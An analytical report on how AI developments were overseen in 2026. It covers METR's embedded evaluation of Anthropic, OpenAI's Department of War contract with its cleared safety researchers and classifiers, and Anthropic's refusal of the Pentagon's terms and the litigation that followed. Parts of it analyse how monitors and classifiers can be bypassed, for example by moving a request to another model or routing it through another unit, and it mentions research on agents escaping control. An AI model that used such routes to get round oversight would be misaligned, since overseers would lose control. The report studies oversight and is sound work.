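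METR's access mattered most where it could compare Anthropic's public and private statements. In the risk report it published in August, Anthropic described a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the version METR read, the central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely an overestimate than an underestimate, but considered a factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

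The public statement hid how close the estimate was to 2, though it was not false. Suppose the best estimate is 1.97 and the error follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.2. The true figure then has a 44% chance of being above 2. Someone who read only that the figure was below 2 might have thought the chance was close to zero.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the models it had in mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe. But METR found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Five days after METR published the review, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed. The timing does not show that METR changed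 the company's mind, and METR's team had been talking to Anthropic's researchers for months.

### What Anthropic removed

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the assessment. This is broader than the set categories in the October terms. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because that evidence could help other developers move faster.

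METR had negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had removed something and whether any of METR's findings depended on the missing material. It disclosed both, and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Otherwise, readers would have judged the conclusions by the weaker evidence that was left, and might have dismissed them. Readers now know that better evidence exists, but they have to trust METR's reading of it "much more than would be ideal", as METR put it.

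Redaction had been less of a problem in the spring. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and METR noted that, apart from exceptions marked in the report, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions. That report was about whether AI agents used inside the companies might escape control. The November assessment was about how fast Anthropic was progressing and why, information that would be valuable to competitors. This is a problem for Amodei's plan because he wanted embedded evaluators so that outsiders could verify promises about pace, and evidence about pace is what a company has the strongest commercial reason to hide.

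Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business committee, asked Anthropic for the full report. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December but accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026) replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. He argued that commercial sensitivity may justify withholding the material from the public but does not prevent a company from showing it privately to a parliamentary committee.

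British governments already do something similar when they keep a ministerial direction secret and send it to two committee chairs. But Anthropic's worry about leaks is reasonable, and a committee of MPs might not be able to judge the technical evidence. A second evaluator with the same access could check METR's interpretation of the data without publishing it, much as engineers in Gujarat repeated the auditors' measurements.

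### Whether access without power is a check

SE Gyges wrote in September, before Anthropic announced the detailed terms, that METR could not be a meaningful check on the company. Gyges thought the most serious objection was that METR is not independent of Anthropic.

METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it worked from a shared research centre that hosts some of them. The free tokens are worth a lot of money. Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker whose main funders have invested in Anthropic, funded the organisation from which METR grew. More recently, METR received $10 million from a RAND Corporation programme that Coefficient Giving had funded. Gyges suspected the money was meant for METR all along, but admitted having no proof. An accountant with comparable ties to a company would probably have to decline to audit it.

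Outside evaluators are also outnumbered. METR had about 35 employees, by Gyges' account, while Anthropic has thousands. The six evaluators now inside Anthropic are far fewer than the OCC's examiners at JPMorgan Chase, who still missed the London Whale's trades.

Gyges gave the least weight to Anthropic's ability to remove METR's staff if they "don't play nice", but still thought the company could at least have signed a legal agreement that gave a real auditor enforceable powers.

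METR has not always claimed to be the kind of check Gyges had in mind. In an earlier statement, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, it wrote that it had not meant to claim to have audited anything or to be providing meaningful oversight.

The argument for embedding evaluators is that outsiders can't judge evidence they never see. Anthropic argues that it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help criminals or competitors, so it lets evaluators see the evidence and publish their reasoned conclusions. The difference between the public and private versions of the August report supports this argument, since a fully independent critic without access would have had only "not yet by a factor of 2" to judge.

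METR's conduct in November also weakens the objection about removal. Its staff inside Anthropic knew they could lose their access and still published a finding that the company had understated something important. Expelling them afterwards would have been conspicuous, which gives METR some authority. But the finding had little effect on Anthropic, and White wrote that the company broadly agreed with the assessment. As with ombudsmen, a better test is a recommendation that would be expensive to follow. Nobody yet knows what would happen if METR advised Anthropic to hold back a model worth billions of dollars, or whether METR would soften the advice to keep its access.

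The arrangement also depends on Anthropic's continued goodwill towards each evaluator. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, reported that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute. This was in September, the same month Amodei promised to let evaluators in. A company may have good reasons to refuse a particular test, but NRC inspectors do not need a power company's agreement to enter its control room.

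METR is well placed to learn of a danger in time, but it has no formal authority to stop a deployment and must persuade someone at Anthropic who has it. Apollo Research has warned that embedding may achieve little if the findings carry little influence, and that warning applies here.

### Who halted models in 2026

The US government and the companies, not embedded evaluators, caused the best-known halts and delays of 2026. The government issued a directive to Anthropic in June and made a request to OpenAI about GPT-5.6. OpenAI decided on its own to pause in August.

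A government directive replaces the company's decision with the government's, and how well it holds up depends on the law behind it. A government request leaves the formal decision with the company, although a developer that sells to the government may find it hard to refuse. The company alone decides on a voluntary pause and can end it at any time.

METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol before OpenAI deployed it and published a summary on 26 June, but evaluating a model is different from deciding whether to release it. All three events also came before Anthropic announced its embedded team, so they provide little evidence of how much influence such a team would have.

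There may have been another pause at the end of November, decided by Anthropic itself. In a parliamentary question recorded in UK Parliament's *USA* (2026), the MP David Reed referred to a decision by Anthropic to pause the release of its next frontier model. The minister who replied did not confirm it, saying only that Britain was closely monitoring developments and talking regularly to the United States.

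### A government power to block

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a law that would add the missing authority by letting the government block risky training. The law would have five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the most advanced AI. A developer would also have to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei still opposes a general pause, which he considers infeasible and undesirable.

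Reporting to a government agency that can stop a deployment would make an embedded evaluator much more like a nuclear resident inspector, who cannot shut down a reactor but reports to an agency that can. The evaluator would not have to persuade the company, and the company would have a reason to fix a problem before the government heard about it.

The waiting period would delay the work without anyone having to find a danger first. METR had access for 78 days for the November assessment and published 85 days after it started, so a similar assessment would not fit into 60 days and would only just fit into 90. Evaluators who are already inside and know the company's systems should be faster, which is a good reason to embed them before the waiting period starts.

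Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture". The objection has some merit, because large developers can afford risk assessments and evaluators more easily than new competitors can. It would be weaker if the law covered only the few companies able to train the most advanced models.

A harder problem is who would use the power to block a model. Staff at the US government's AI testing centre have reportedly been asked to report informally to the White House. If the same people advised on whether to block a model, a president could press them to clear a dangerous one or delay one from a company he disliked. After *Trump v. Slaughter*, Congress would struggle to protect the head of a new AI regulator from dismissal. It could instead require the regulator to publish its reasons for each decision and let the evaluators disclose when the regulator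 had gone against their advice.

Anthropic plans to propose by 15 December how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence. Public funding could end evaluators' reliance on donors and free tokens. That would answer part of Gyges' main objection, though the social ties would remain. With a legal right of access, an evaluator could stay even if the company disliked the findings.

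## Lab safety staff inside government and customer organisations

METR's evaluators work inside the company that builds the model, whereas the safety researchers OpenAI promised to the Department of War would watch a model while a customer uses it, which is where most of the harm from a mistake would occur. The Department could not fire them, because OpenAI employs them, but it decides who may use its networks and what they may see there.

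### What is public about the agreement

The two sides reached their agreement on 27 February 2026. OpenAI published a description with some of the contract's wording the next day, and on 2 March added new wording about surveillance. It has not published the whole contract, so many of the terms are known only from the company's account of them:

| Term | Where it appears |
|---|---|
| Use for "all lawful purposes" | Contract text quoted by OpenAI |
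| No independent direction of autonomous weapons where law or policy requires human control | Contract text quoted by OpenAI |
| No intentional domestic surveillance of Americans | Contract text added on 2 March |
| No use by the Department's intelligence agencies | OpenAI's description |
| Cloud hosting only | OpenAI's description |
| A safety stack that OpenAI runs | OpenAI's description |
| Engineers at military sites | OpenAI's description and a released amendment |
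| Safety researchers in the loop | OpenAI's description |
| Termination if the government breaks the terms | OpenAI's description |
| System oversight | A released amendment, with the text blacked out |

The quoted text mostly covers what the Department may do with the model. Nearly everything that would help OpenAI detect or stop a forbidden use is in the company's description, which does not bind the Department.

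The limit on weapons applies only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", so the Department might be able to loosen it by changing its own policy. OpenAI answers that the contract refers to laws and policies as they stood when it was signed. That is plausible for the Department's directive on autonomous weapons, which the text cites with its date, January 2023, but less plausible for the surveillance rules, most of which the text lists without dates. *OpenAI’s Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, as saying that nothing OpenAI had released would prevent later changes to the policies.

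More of the contract became public through a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) draws on more than 400 pages the outlet obtained. An amendment dated 27 February provides for OpenAI engineers to work within the military and help government employees install and use the system. The engineers can go to "warfighting support settings", including combatant commands, which are the headquarters that direct American military operations.

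The same amendment has a section called "System Oversight", which the government blacked out entirely. It might give the safety researchers the power to halt the system, or it might say only that the Department will supervise its own staff. The papers released for Google and xAI have no such section. This is weak evidence that OpenAI got better terms, because the government had not yet released those companies' contracts for classified networks.

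It is unclear which text is in force. When The Intercept asked about the document with the phrase "minimal refusal rates", a government lawyer confirmed that it was the signed contract, then hours later told the outlet to disregard the confirmation. On 1 May the Department announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, for its classified networks. In July, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) asked whether OpenAI's terms were still those of February and complained that the Department had given Congress almost no details of any of the contracts.

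### The staff on site

OpenAI has not announced how many engineers or safety researchers it has placed with the Department, where the researchers work, whom they report to, or what they do each day. The released amendment shows that the engineers have a contractual route into military headquarters. The researchers could be working beside them, or could be in a San Francisco office, relying on what the engineers send back.

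The number of researchers matters because the military uses AI so much. Warren's letter cites Department figures showing that more than 1.3 million of its people had written tens of millions of prompts in five months. If the total was 30 million, that is about 200,000 a day. Someone who read one prompt a minute for eight hours would get through 480, so reading all of them would take more than 400 people. These figures cover GenAI.mil, an unclassified platform, before ChatGPT was added. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that ChatGPT joined on 31 August, for work such as planning, logistics and administration. Use on the classified networks may be much lower, but a few researchers would still have to rely on classifiers to select what they read.

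The 2025 contracts with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, each worth up to $200 million, gave the companies some ways to learn about military uses and warn about them. The Department could brief them on its missions, and they had to supply forecasts of the risks of upcoming models. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer now at the AI Now Institute, told The Intercept that companies have a conflict of interest when they report the risks of their own products. The forecasts also cover models in general, so they are a poor substitute for knowing how a particular unit recently used a particular model.

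### Anthropic's engineers and Google's terms

Anthropic seems to have already had on-site staff and a safety stack when OpenAI presented its own as an improvement on earlier arrangements. Amodei (2026) says in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that Anthropic's Claude models were the first from a leading developer on the government's classified networks. The newsletter writer thezvi reported in *A Tale of Three Contracts* that Anthropic's engineers helped install the system and could monitor queries, and that classifiers could refuse a request or flag it for later analysis. thezvi relied partly on private sources and did not know whether the contract guaranteed any of this or the Department merely allowed it.

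Anthropic later gave a very different account of its position. Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reported that in April, during its legal dispute with the government, the company told an appeals court that it had no visibility into Claude, no technical control over it and no "kill switch" once the Pentagon had deployed it. According to AIChief, a sworn declaration for the company stated that a contractor ran Claude on a government system cut off from outside networks, that Anthropic could not see what users typed, and that any change to the model needed the Pentagon's approval and someone there to install it.

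Both accounts can be true. An engineer with a clearance might have read queries at the customer's site, with the customer's permission, while nobody at Anthropic's offices could see anything. The accounts may also describe different systems or different months. Anthropic had a reason to play down its control, because the government was accusing it of being able to interfere with military operations. But a sworn statement is better evidence than an account from unnamed sources, and it suggests that whatever monitoring the engineers did gave the company no way to stop the model.

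A developer may know little about how a customer uses its tools. The Intercept reports that when Bloomberg News asked Amodei whether the military had used Anthropic's tools in an airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren on the first day of the Iran war, he said he did not know.

Google's published terms are weaker than OpenAI's. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) reports that Google agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request, while OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over its own. Google's contract gives it no "right to control or veto lawful government operational decision-making", according to the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*. The contract says the system "is not intended for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without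 appropriate human oversight, but legal experts cited by The Decoder thought these clauses could not be enforced. More than 600 Google employees had protested against the deal in a letter, arguing that the company could be sure of avoiding such harms only by refusing all classified work.

### Engineers at business customers

Anthropic is spending $100 million on an academy to train 10,000 forward-deployed engineers for business customers by the end of 2027, with trainees from companies such as Accenture, Bain and Deloitte. Many of them will presumably keep working for those companies, which would put them even further from Anthropic's safety team than engineers on Anthropic's own payroll.

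Such an engineer is well placed to notice a danger because he connects the model to the customer's data and tools, reads its mistakes and hears the staff's complaints. But his job is to make the product work, so stopping it would usually mean failing at his job. In the earlier model of a monitor's choice, the first set of numbers gave a threshold of 70%. If stopping also makes him miss a delivery target, and he loses 2 more units for that whether or not he was right, his threshold rises to 90%.

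He can, however, disconnect the model from one tool, narrow its instructions or send a task back to human staff, and call any of these a repair rather than a stop. The water company's crews handed over jobs in much the same way. These small fixes may prevent many accidents, but they work badly for a danger the customer wants to accept, because the customer can ask him to undo them.

Business customers usually reach a model over the public internet, through servers run by the developer or a cloud provider. The developer can therefore often read the logs, subject to its privacy terms, and suspend an account remotely. An engineer at a bank may be able to get a deployment stopped by calling a colleague at the developer. It is much less clear that a researcher on a classified network can do the same.

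### What the researchers could see

A stop needs five things to go right, and the public evidence on OpenAI's arrangement is uneven:

| Link | Mark | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| A researcher learns of the danger in time | Doubtful | Classifiers may flag requests, but secrecy limits who can look into them |
| The researcher has the right to call a halt | Undocumented | No released text gives this right |
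| The researcher chooses to call it | Doubtful | OpenAI wants to keep the customer, and has published no protection for the researcher |
| Someone carries it out | Supported for filters, doubtful for anything larger | OpenAI says that it runs and updates the filters |
| The halt holds until the danger is fixed | Doubtful | The Department has other suppliers, and no published rule covers restarting |

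OpenAI says its system will let it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines (mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions). It was more modest in the principles for national security partnerships that it published in July. In them, it accepted that there are "highly sensitive environments where our visibility may appropriately be limited", and said that audit logs and classifiers for detecting misuse should supplement government oversight "where the risk warrants". OpenAI says in *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) that the principles apply to its existing work with the Department of War.

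Both statements could be true if the classifiers run on the classified network and block requests that no OpenAI employee reads. That would help with dangers somebody had foreseen, but researchers would not learn from it that the model had begun to fail in a new way. To find that out, someone with a clearance and a need to know would have to read the flagged requests.

Classifiers also work from the wording of a request, not its purpose. A request to sort a million location records looks much the same whether the user is searching for a missing aircraft crew or tracking Americans. The exclusion of intelligence agencies has a similar weakness. Laperruque (2026), in *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI’s Deal With the Department of Defense*, asked what would prevent an intelligence agency from getting another part of the Department to run a task for it, or from using the system through a joint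 task force. An engineer who knows the unit might notice such a workaround, which a filter would probably miss.

### Who could call a halt

No public document gives a safety researcher the right to halt a use of the model. If such a right exists, it is in the blacked-out section or in OpenAI's internal rules. Altman told staff that they would not make operational decisions, which makes a broad power to halt unlikely but does not rule out a power to block something on technical grounds.

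The company itself has more authority than its researchers. Goldman reported that Altman told employees OpenAI would keep control of how it implements its safeguards, which models it deploys and where. Under the July principles, "sustained or systemic misalignment" with a partner may also lead OpenAI to "narrow, suspend, or end" the partnership. That threshold is high, because a single grave incident is neither sustained nor systemic, and OpenAI does not commit to acting even after a series of incidents. OpenAI promises "a set process" for deciding which uses to support, but the principles do not specify who would decide on a suspension or whether a researcher could start one.

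A researcher would also need to know what counts as a violation. OpenAI's red line in February barred using its technology "to direct autonomous weapons systems". The July principles leave room for uses related to targeting. They require people to make informed decisions about the conditions, such as the type of target and the limits on time and place, but not to decide on every action. OpenAI says the two documents are consistent. The later one may be more realistic about how armies use software, but it depends on words such as "appropriate" and "meaningful", and two honest people could disagree about how they apply to the same strike. The committees that monitor drug trials avoid this problem by agreeing on numbers beforehand.

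OpenAI expects its decisions to build up into a kind of "case law", which could give researchers the precedents they need. But it promises to share those precedents within the company, subject to legal and security limits, so outsiders may not be able to tell whether its standards have changed.

Even a researcher with the right to halt might not use it. Secrecy reduces what he could gain from a correct stop and what he could lose by keeping quiet, because few people would learn of either. If secrecy halves both in the earlier model, his threshold rises from 70% to 93%. He would also know that his employer worries about competitors. *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026) reports that Altman, at the meeting where he discussed operational decisions, said another company, presumably xAI, would offer to do whatever the government wanted. Altman hoped that better models would persuade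 the government to work with OpenAI "even if our safety stack annoys them".

At least one senior employee, Caitlin Kalinowski, resigned over the deal on 7 March. She led OpenAI's work on robotics and consumer hardware and was not one of the cleared researchers. She said that surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation deserved more deliberation than they got (Glover, 2026, *Is OpenAI's Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?*). Resigning draws attention to a problem, but it also leaves the company with one fewer person inclined to object.

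### Whether a halt would take effect

OpenAI's best evidence concerns the fourth link. If OpenAI runs the filters and can reach the servers the model runs on, it can block a type of request by changing a classifier. The user's next attempt then fails without anyone in the Department having to obey an order. This is more like the rocket's destruct system than the mine inspector's order, and it is an advantage over giving the customer a copy of the model. Altman's exclusion of "edge systems", such as aircraft and drones, keeps the model off machines that OpenAI could not reach.

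"Cloud" may not mean the same thing on a classified network, where a cloud can be closed to the outside world, as the system that ran Claude was. OpenAI says that it will be "running and updating classifiers", but it has not said whether an update needs the Department's approval or a government employee to install it. If it does, the Department can block a change to the classifiers by doing nothing. The government has also argued, in response to Anthropic's lawsuit, that the company's access to its "technical and operational warfighting infrastructure" would create an "unacceptable risk", according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon files first rebuttal to Anthropic lawsuit*. A department that sees a developer's access as a danger in itself has a reason to keep the final say over updates.

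OpenAI would find it harder to suspend one user or unit than to change a filter. People on GenAI.mil reach ChatGPT through the Department's own portal, which also offers Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok, so the Department presumably manages their accounts. OpenAI would need to know which requests came from that user or unit, and it has not said that it receives this information on either kind of network.

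OpenAI's most complete way to stop a deployment is to end the contract, but its right to do so depends on wording that it has not released. Tillipman explains that under an ordinary federal contract, a company that disagrees with the government must usually keep working and seek money later. According to Jack Poulson, OpenAI's 2025 award was a more flexible kind of deal called an Other Transaction Agreement. Under such an agreement, the parties have only the termination and dispute rights they negotiated. Tillipman adds that by the time a company terminates, the conduct it objects to has already happened. She also cites a Washington Post report that if Anthropic had told the military to stop using Claude, the administration would have used government powers to keep it, at least until a replacement was ready.

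A researcher who lost their clearance could no longer read the logs. They also couldn't update the filters if updates have to be made on the classified network. OpenAI could send a colleague, but a new clearance can take a long time.

Whether the work continues in the meantime depends on what "in the loop" means. If the work needs a researcher's consent, removing the only cleared researcher would stop it, and the Department would have a strong reason to clear another quickly. If the researchers only advise, the Department could carry on without them. Nothing OpenAI has published suggests that work must pause when no researcher is available.

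A halt also has to last, but a user whose request ChatGPT refuses can put the same request to Gemini or Grok a moment later on the same portal. The Department says it wants several suppliers to avoid depending on one. That is sensible purchasing, but it means OpenAI can halt its own model without ending the dangerous use. Switching to another model may well solve the problem if the danger is a fault in OpenAI's. But if the task itself is dangerous, users can take it to whichever company has the least restrictive filters, and Google has reportedly agreed to adjust its own on request.

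### Whether the layers together are enough

OpenAI counts its cleared staff as one layer of protection alongside existing law, the contract, cloud hosting and the safety stack. It argues that together these layers protect its red lines better than the usage policies other developers relied on. Katrina Mulligan, its head of national security partnerships, wrote that critics were wrong to imagine that a single contract clause stood between Americans and mass surveillance. By her account, which Glover quotes, the Department's position was "build the model however you want, refuse whatever requests you want", as long as OpenAI did not try to govern military operations through its policies. She also thought technical controls were often more reliable than contract clauses.

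She has a good point about technical controls, because a filter acts when the request is made, while a contract clause can only be enforced after someone discovers a breach. Tillipman, who is otherwise critical of the deal, agrees that the safety stack may be the most meaningful protection available.

Several layers can also catch far more forbidden uses than one layer can. If four layers each missed 20% of forbidden uses and failed independently, only 0.16% would get past all four. But if the Department's lawyers had declared the use lawful in one case in ten, and this defeated every layer, about 10% would get through, more than sixty times as many.

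Critics mainly worry about a shared failure of this kind. The contract permits all lawful purposes, and in practice the government decides first what is lawful. If OpenAI accepts the government's view that a use is lawful, the clause no longer forbids that use, there is no reason for the filter to block it, and a researcher has nothing to report. Altman has said OpenAI would refuse unconstitutional orders whatever the Department thought of them, which would keep the safety stack independent of the government's lawyers. But he has also said that interpreting the law is not the company's job, and thezvi could not see how to reconcile the two statements.

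Tillipman asks which term takes precedence if the safety stack blocks something lawful. The published text does not settle this. In January, Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth had told the Department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". She reads this as covering technical limits as well as contractual ones. OpenAI would reply that it negotiated full discretion over the stack a month later. If so, publishing that clause would answer much of the criticism, and it seems unlikely to reveal a military secret.

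Cloud hosting may also protect less than it appears to. OpenAI argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need the model on the weapon itself. Glover reports that an unnamed source told The Verge that much of the work of identifying and tracking targets happens in the cloud, and that mass surveillance could hardly happen anywhere else. If so, a model kept off the drone could still be used for everything up to the final step. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, objected to the agreement's vague wording, which she said would let the company's leaders avoid lying to employees if the Pentagon used the model lawfully without their knowledge.

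OpenAI increasingly looks to public institutions for oversight. The July principles say that it "is not a government oversight body" and that it should not deploy powerful systems where no appropriate body can oversee their use. OpenAI's *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security* (August 2026) promises $5 million in training, technical support and credits for OpenAI products over the following year. The company also plans to test tools that let official reviewers examine the inputs, outputs and actions behind a decision made with AI.

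There is a sound democratic case for this, because an elected legislature has a better claim to judge military conduct than a company that sells to the military. Reviewers with paper files also cannot keep up with software. But $5 million is only 2.5% of the maximum value of OpenAI's 2025 contract. Many of the likely reviewers, such as inspectors general, can only make recommendations, and they would mostly examine decisions after the event. Only authorised government officials would have access to the findings, so a reviewer could discover a dangerous fault in a model without OpenAI's safety researchers hearing about it.

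## What happened when a lab refused its government customer

Anthropic refused the Department of War in February 2026. It lost its place on the military's networks, but only after the Department had spent more than seven months replacing its models. No public dispute has yet tested whether OpenAI could refuse the Department and make the refusal hold.

### The refusal

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic gave them looser terms than ordinary customers, allowing offensive cyber operations, for example, but ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Department asked for a new contract that would allow "all lawful uses", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but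 kept those two. These were the main events of 2026:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 January | Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth orders "any lawful use" wording into the Department's AI contracts |
| 24 February | Hegseth gives Anthropic three days to accept |
| 26 February | Anthropic publicly refuses |
| 27 February | President Trump orders all agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and OpenAI reaches its own agreement |
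| 3 March | Hegseth designates Anthropic a "supply chain risk" under two statutes |
| 9 March | Anthropic challenges the designations in two courts |
| 26 March | A judge in California temporarily blocks Trump's order and one designation |
| 8 April | The federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) declines to suspend the other |
| 27 August | The California judge rules for Anthropic |
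| 25 September | The D.C. Circuit rules against it, 2–1 |
| 13 October | Anthropic asks the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case |

Hegseth had also threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the two limits. Using the Act would have meant treating Claude as essential to national security, despite a designation that labeled it a danger. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received notice of the designation, the official who had written the case for it emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

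### Two statutes and two rulings

A supply chain risk designation lets the Department exclude a company from sensitive systems. The first statute, 10 U.S.C. 3252, concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert such a system. Under Secretary Emil Michael, who wrote the case against Anthropic, had warned that the company might disable Claude in the middle of an operation. The government did not dispute Anthropic's evidence that it could not disable a model once it was installed. Government lawyers then argued that the real danger was a sabotaged future version.

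Judge Rita Lin found no factual basis for that fear. She ruled that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising them in public, and that they had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She also noted that the Department was free to choose another supplier.

The second statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, defines risk more broadly, and only the D.C. Circuit hears challenges under it. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the court's majority held that a company can be a risk without a bad motive, because the definition depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and the Department cannot use an old version for ever. The majority also found that the Department had excluded Anthropic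 for refusing a contract term rather than for its speech. This is hard to reconcile with Lin's finding.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had aimed the law at deception and subversion, not at a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of limits the government dislikes. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) similarly objects that the majority relied on a dictionary even though Congress had explained which threats it had in mind.

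The ruling matters for every developer that sells to the military. CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, notes in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the majority took "manipulate" to mean little more than skilfully arranging or controlling something. On that reading, OpenAI's safety stack may fit the definition better than Anthropic's limits did, because the stack can block a request. OpenAI's best defence would be that the Department agreed to the stack. Henderson warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk being designated too.

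Anthropic's request for a rehearing was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably grant it. At the start of December, the first designation was void and the second was still in force, as far as is publicly known.

### What the refusal stopped

Anthropic's refusal does not seem to have ended any existing use. Tillipman notes that, according to the company, its Pentagon contracts never included mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. By refusing, Anthropic kept its prohibition on these uses in its terms, but it could not check whether the military obeyed. The government version of Claude gave each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic could not see the scores, and the software that produced them could not block anything.

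Meanwhile the military went on using Claude for other work. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that Claude was proposing targets in the Iran war through a system built by the software company Palantir. In early March the Department had told its units to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, or by the start of September. Vincent reported on 11 September that the removal was still unfinished (*DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026). In October Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said that Claude had "already been replaced" with no effect on operations (Stan, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*, 2026). Qué! reported that the withdrawal came more than a month after the deadline and that nobody had explained the delay (*El Pentágono deja de usar Claude de Anthropic*, 2026).

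Palantir sells the system that had to change models, so Sankar had a reason to describe the switch as painless. But if he was right, Anthropic's refusal did not force any military operation to pause.

Some civilian agencies stopped using Claude much faster than the military did. The government's personnel office blocked it on the day of Trump's order, and the Treasury removed Anthropic's models within a week. The agency responsible for nuclear weapons told its teams to pause any work that used the models. These agencies presumably depended on Claude less than commanders at war did. The difference suggests that the military's seven months had more to do with its need for a replacement than with any difficulty in turning off a model.

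The replacement suppliers accepted looser terms, and OpenAI, for example, agreed to allow all lawful uses. By June the Department was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI for its classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

Anthropic may have had more influence on OpenAI's contract than on its own. Hundreds of employees at OpenAI and Google signed a letter supporting Anthropic's position, and a boycott of OpenAI helped make Claude the most popular app in Apple's store. Tillipman attributes OpenAI's added wording on surveillance to this backlash, so OpenAI might not have added it if Anthropic had quietly given in.

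### What it cost Anthropic

The Department cancelled its contracts with Anthropic, including a July 2025 agreement worth up to $200 million, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The larger threat came from Hegseth's announcement that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, even on unrelated work. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cut its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients by 50% to 100%, and its total revenue for 2026 by several billion dollars. More than 100 business customers told the company they had doubts about working with it. One partner switched to a competitor's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration.

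That estimate shows how much Anthropic stood to lose, not how much it lost, because Lin blocked the government's broadest measures within a month. The government pointed out that Anthropic's revenue had grown during the spring, but Lin gave this little weight because her injunction was already protecting the company. Another developer considering a refusal could not count on getting an injunction so quickly, and would have to consider the full potential loss.

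The dispute could also discourage a developer's staff from asking questions. Michael distrusted Anthropic partly because an executive there had questioned a contractor about Claude's part in a military operation, which press reports identified as the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Lin found no sign that Anthropic had tried to stop this use of Claude, and Amodei had told the Department that he did not object to it. A safety researcher working with the military would have to ask such questions routinely. In the earlier model of a monitor's choice, retaliation against his employer would raise *R*, even if nobody retaliated against him personally.

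### Substitution

When one supplier refuses, the use stops only during the gap between losing its product and getting a replacement. The military needed about seven months to replace Claude. If Anthropic had been able to withdraw Claude on 27 February, some operations might have stopped for that long. But Anthropic could not, and Hegseth ordered it to keep supplying the Department for up to six months, so Claude stayed until its replacements were ready.

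The next refusal would probably achieve less, because the Department now has agreements with several developers and has practised moving its work from one to another. A refusal can still make a use more expensive or leave the military with a worse model for a while, but these effects are much weaker than a halt.

Several suppliers could stop a use only if all of them refused. Suppose that OpenAI, Google and xAI would each independently refuse a particular dangerous use 80% of the time. All three would then refuse it 51% of the time. If the treatment of Anthropic lowered each company's rate from 80% to 50%, all three would refuse only about 13% of the time. A customer that punishes one supplier can therefore make the others much less likely to block a use.

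Switching suppliers may not make a use safer, either. Amodei had said that some uses were beyond what "today's technology" could do safely and reliably. If he was right, a competitor's model would have much the same problem.

### The Department's case

The government and its supporters say that elected leaders, not contractors, should decide how the military uses AI. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

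1. Officials who answer to voters should decide how the country fights.
2. The law already limits what those officials may do, and Congress can change it.
3. A supplier that forbids a lawful use takes part of the decision away from them.
4. A supplier that could restrict its product during an operation would put soldiers in danger.
5. A supplier should therefore accept every lawful use or give up the business.

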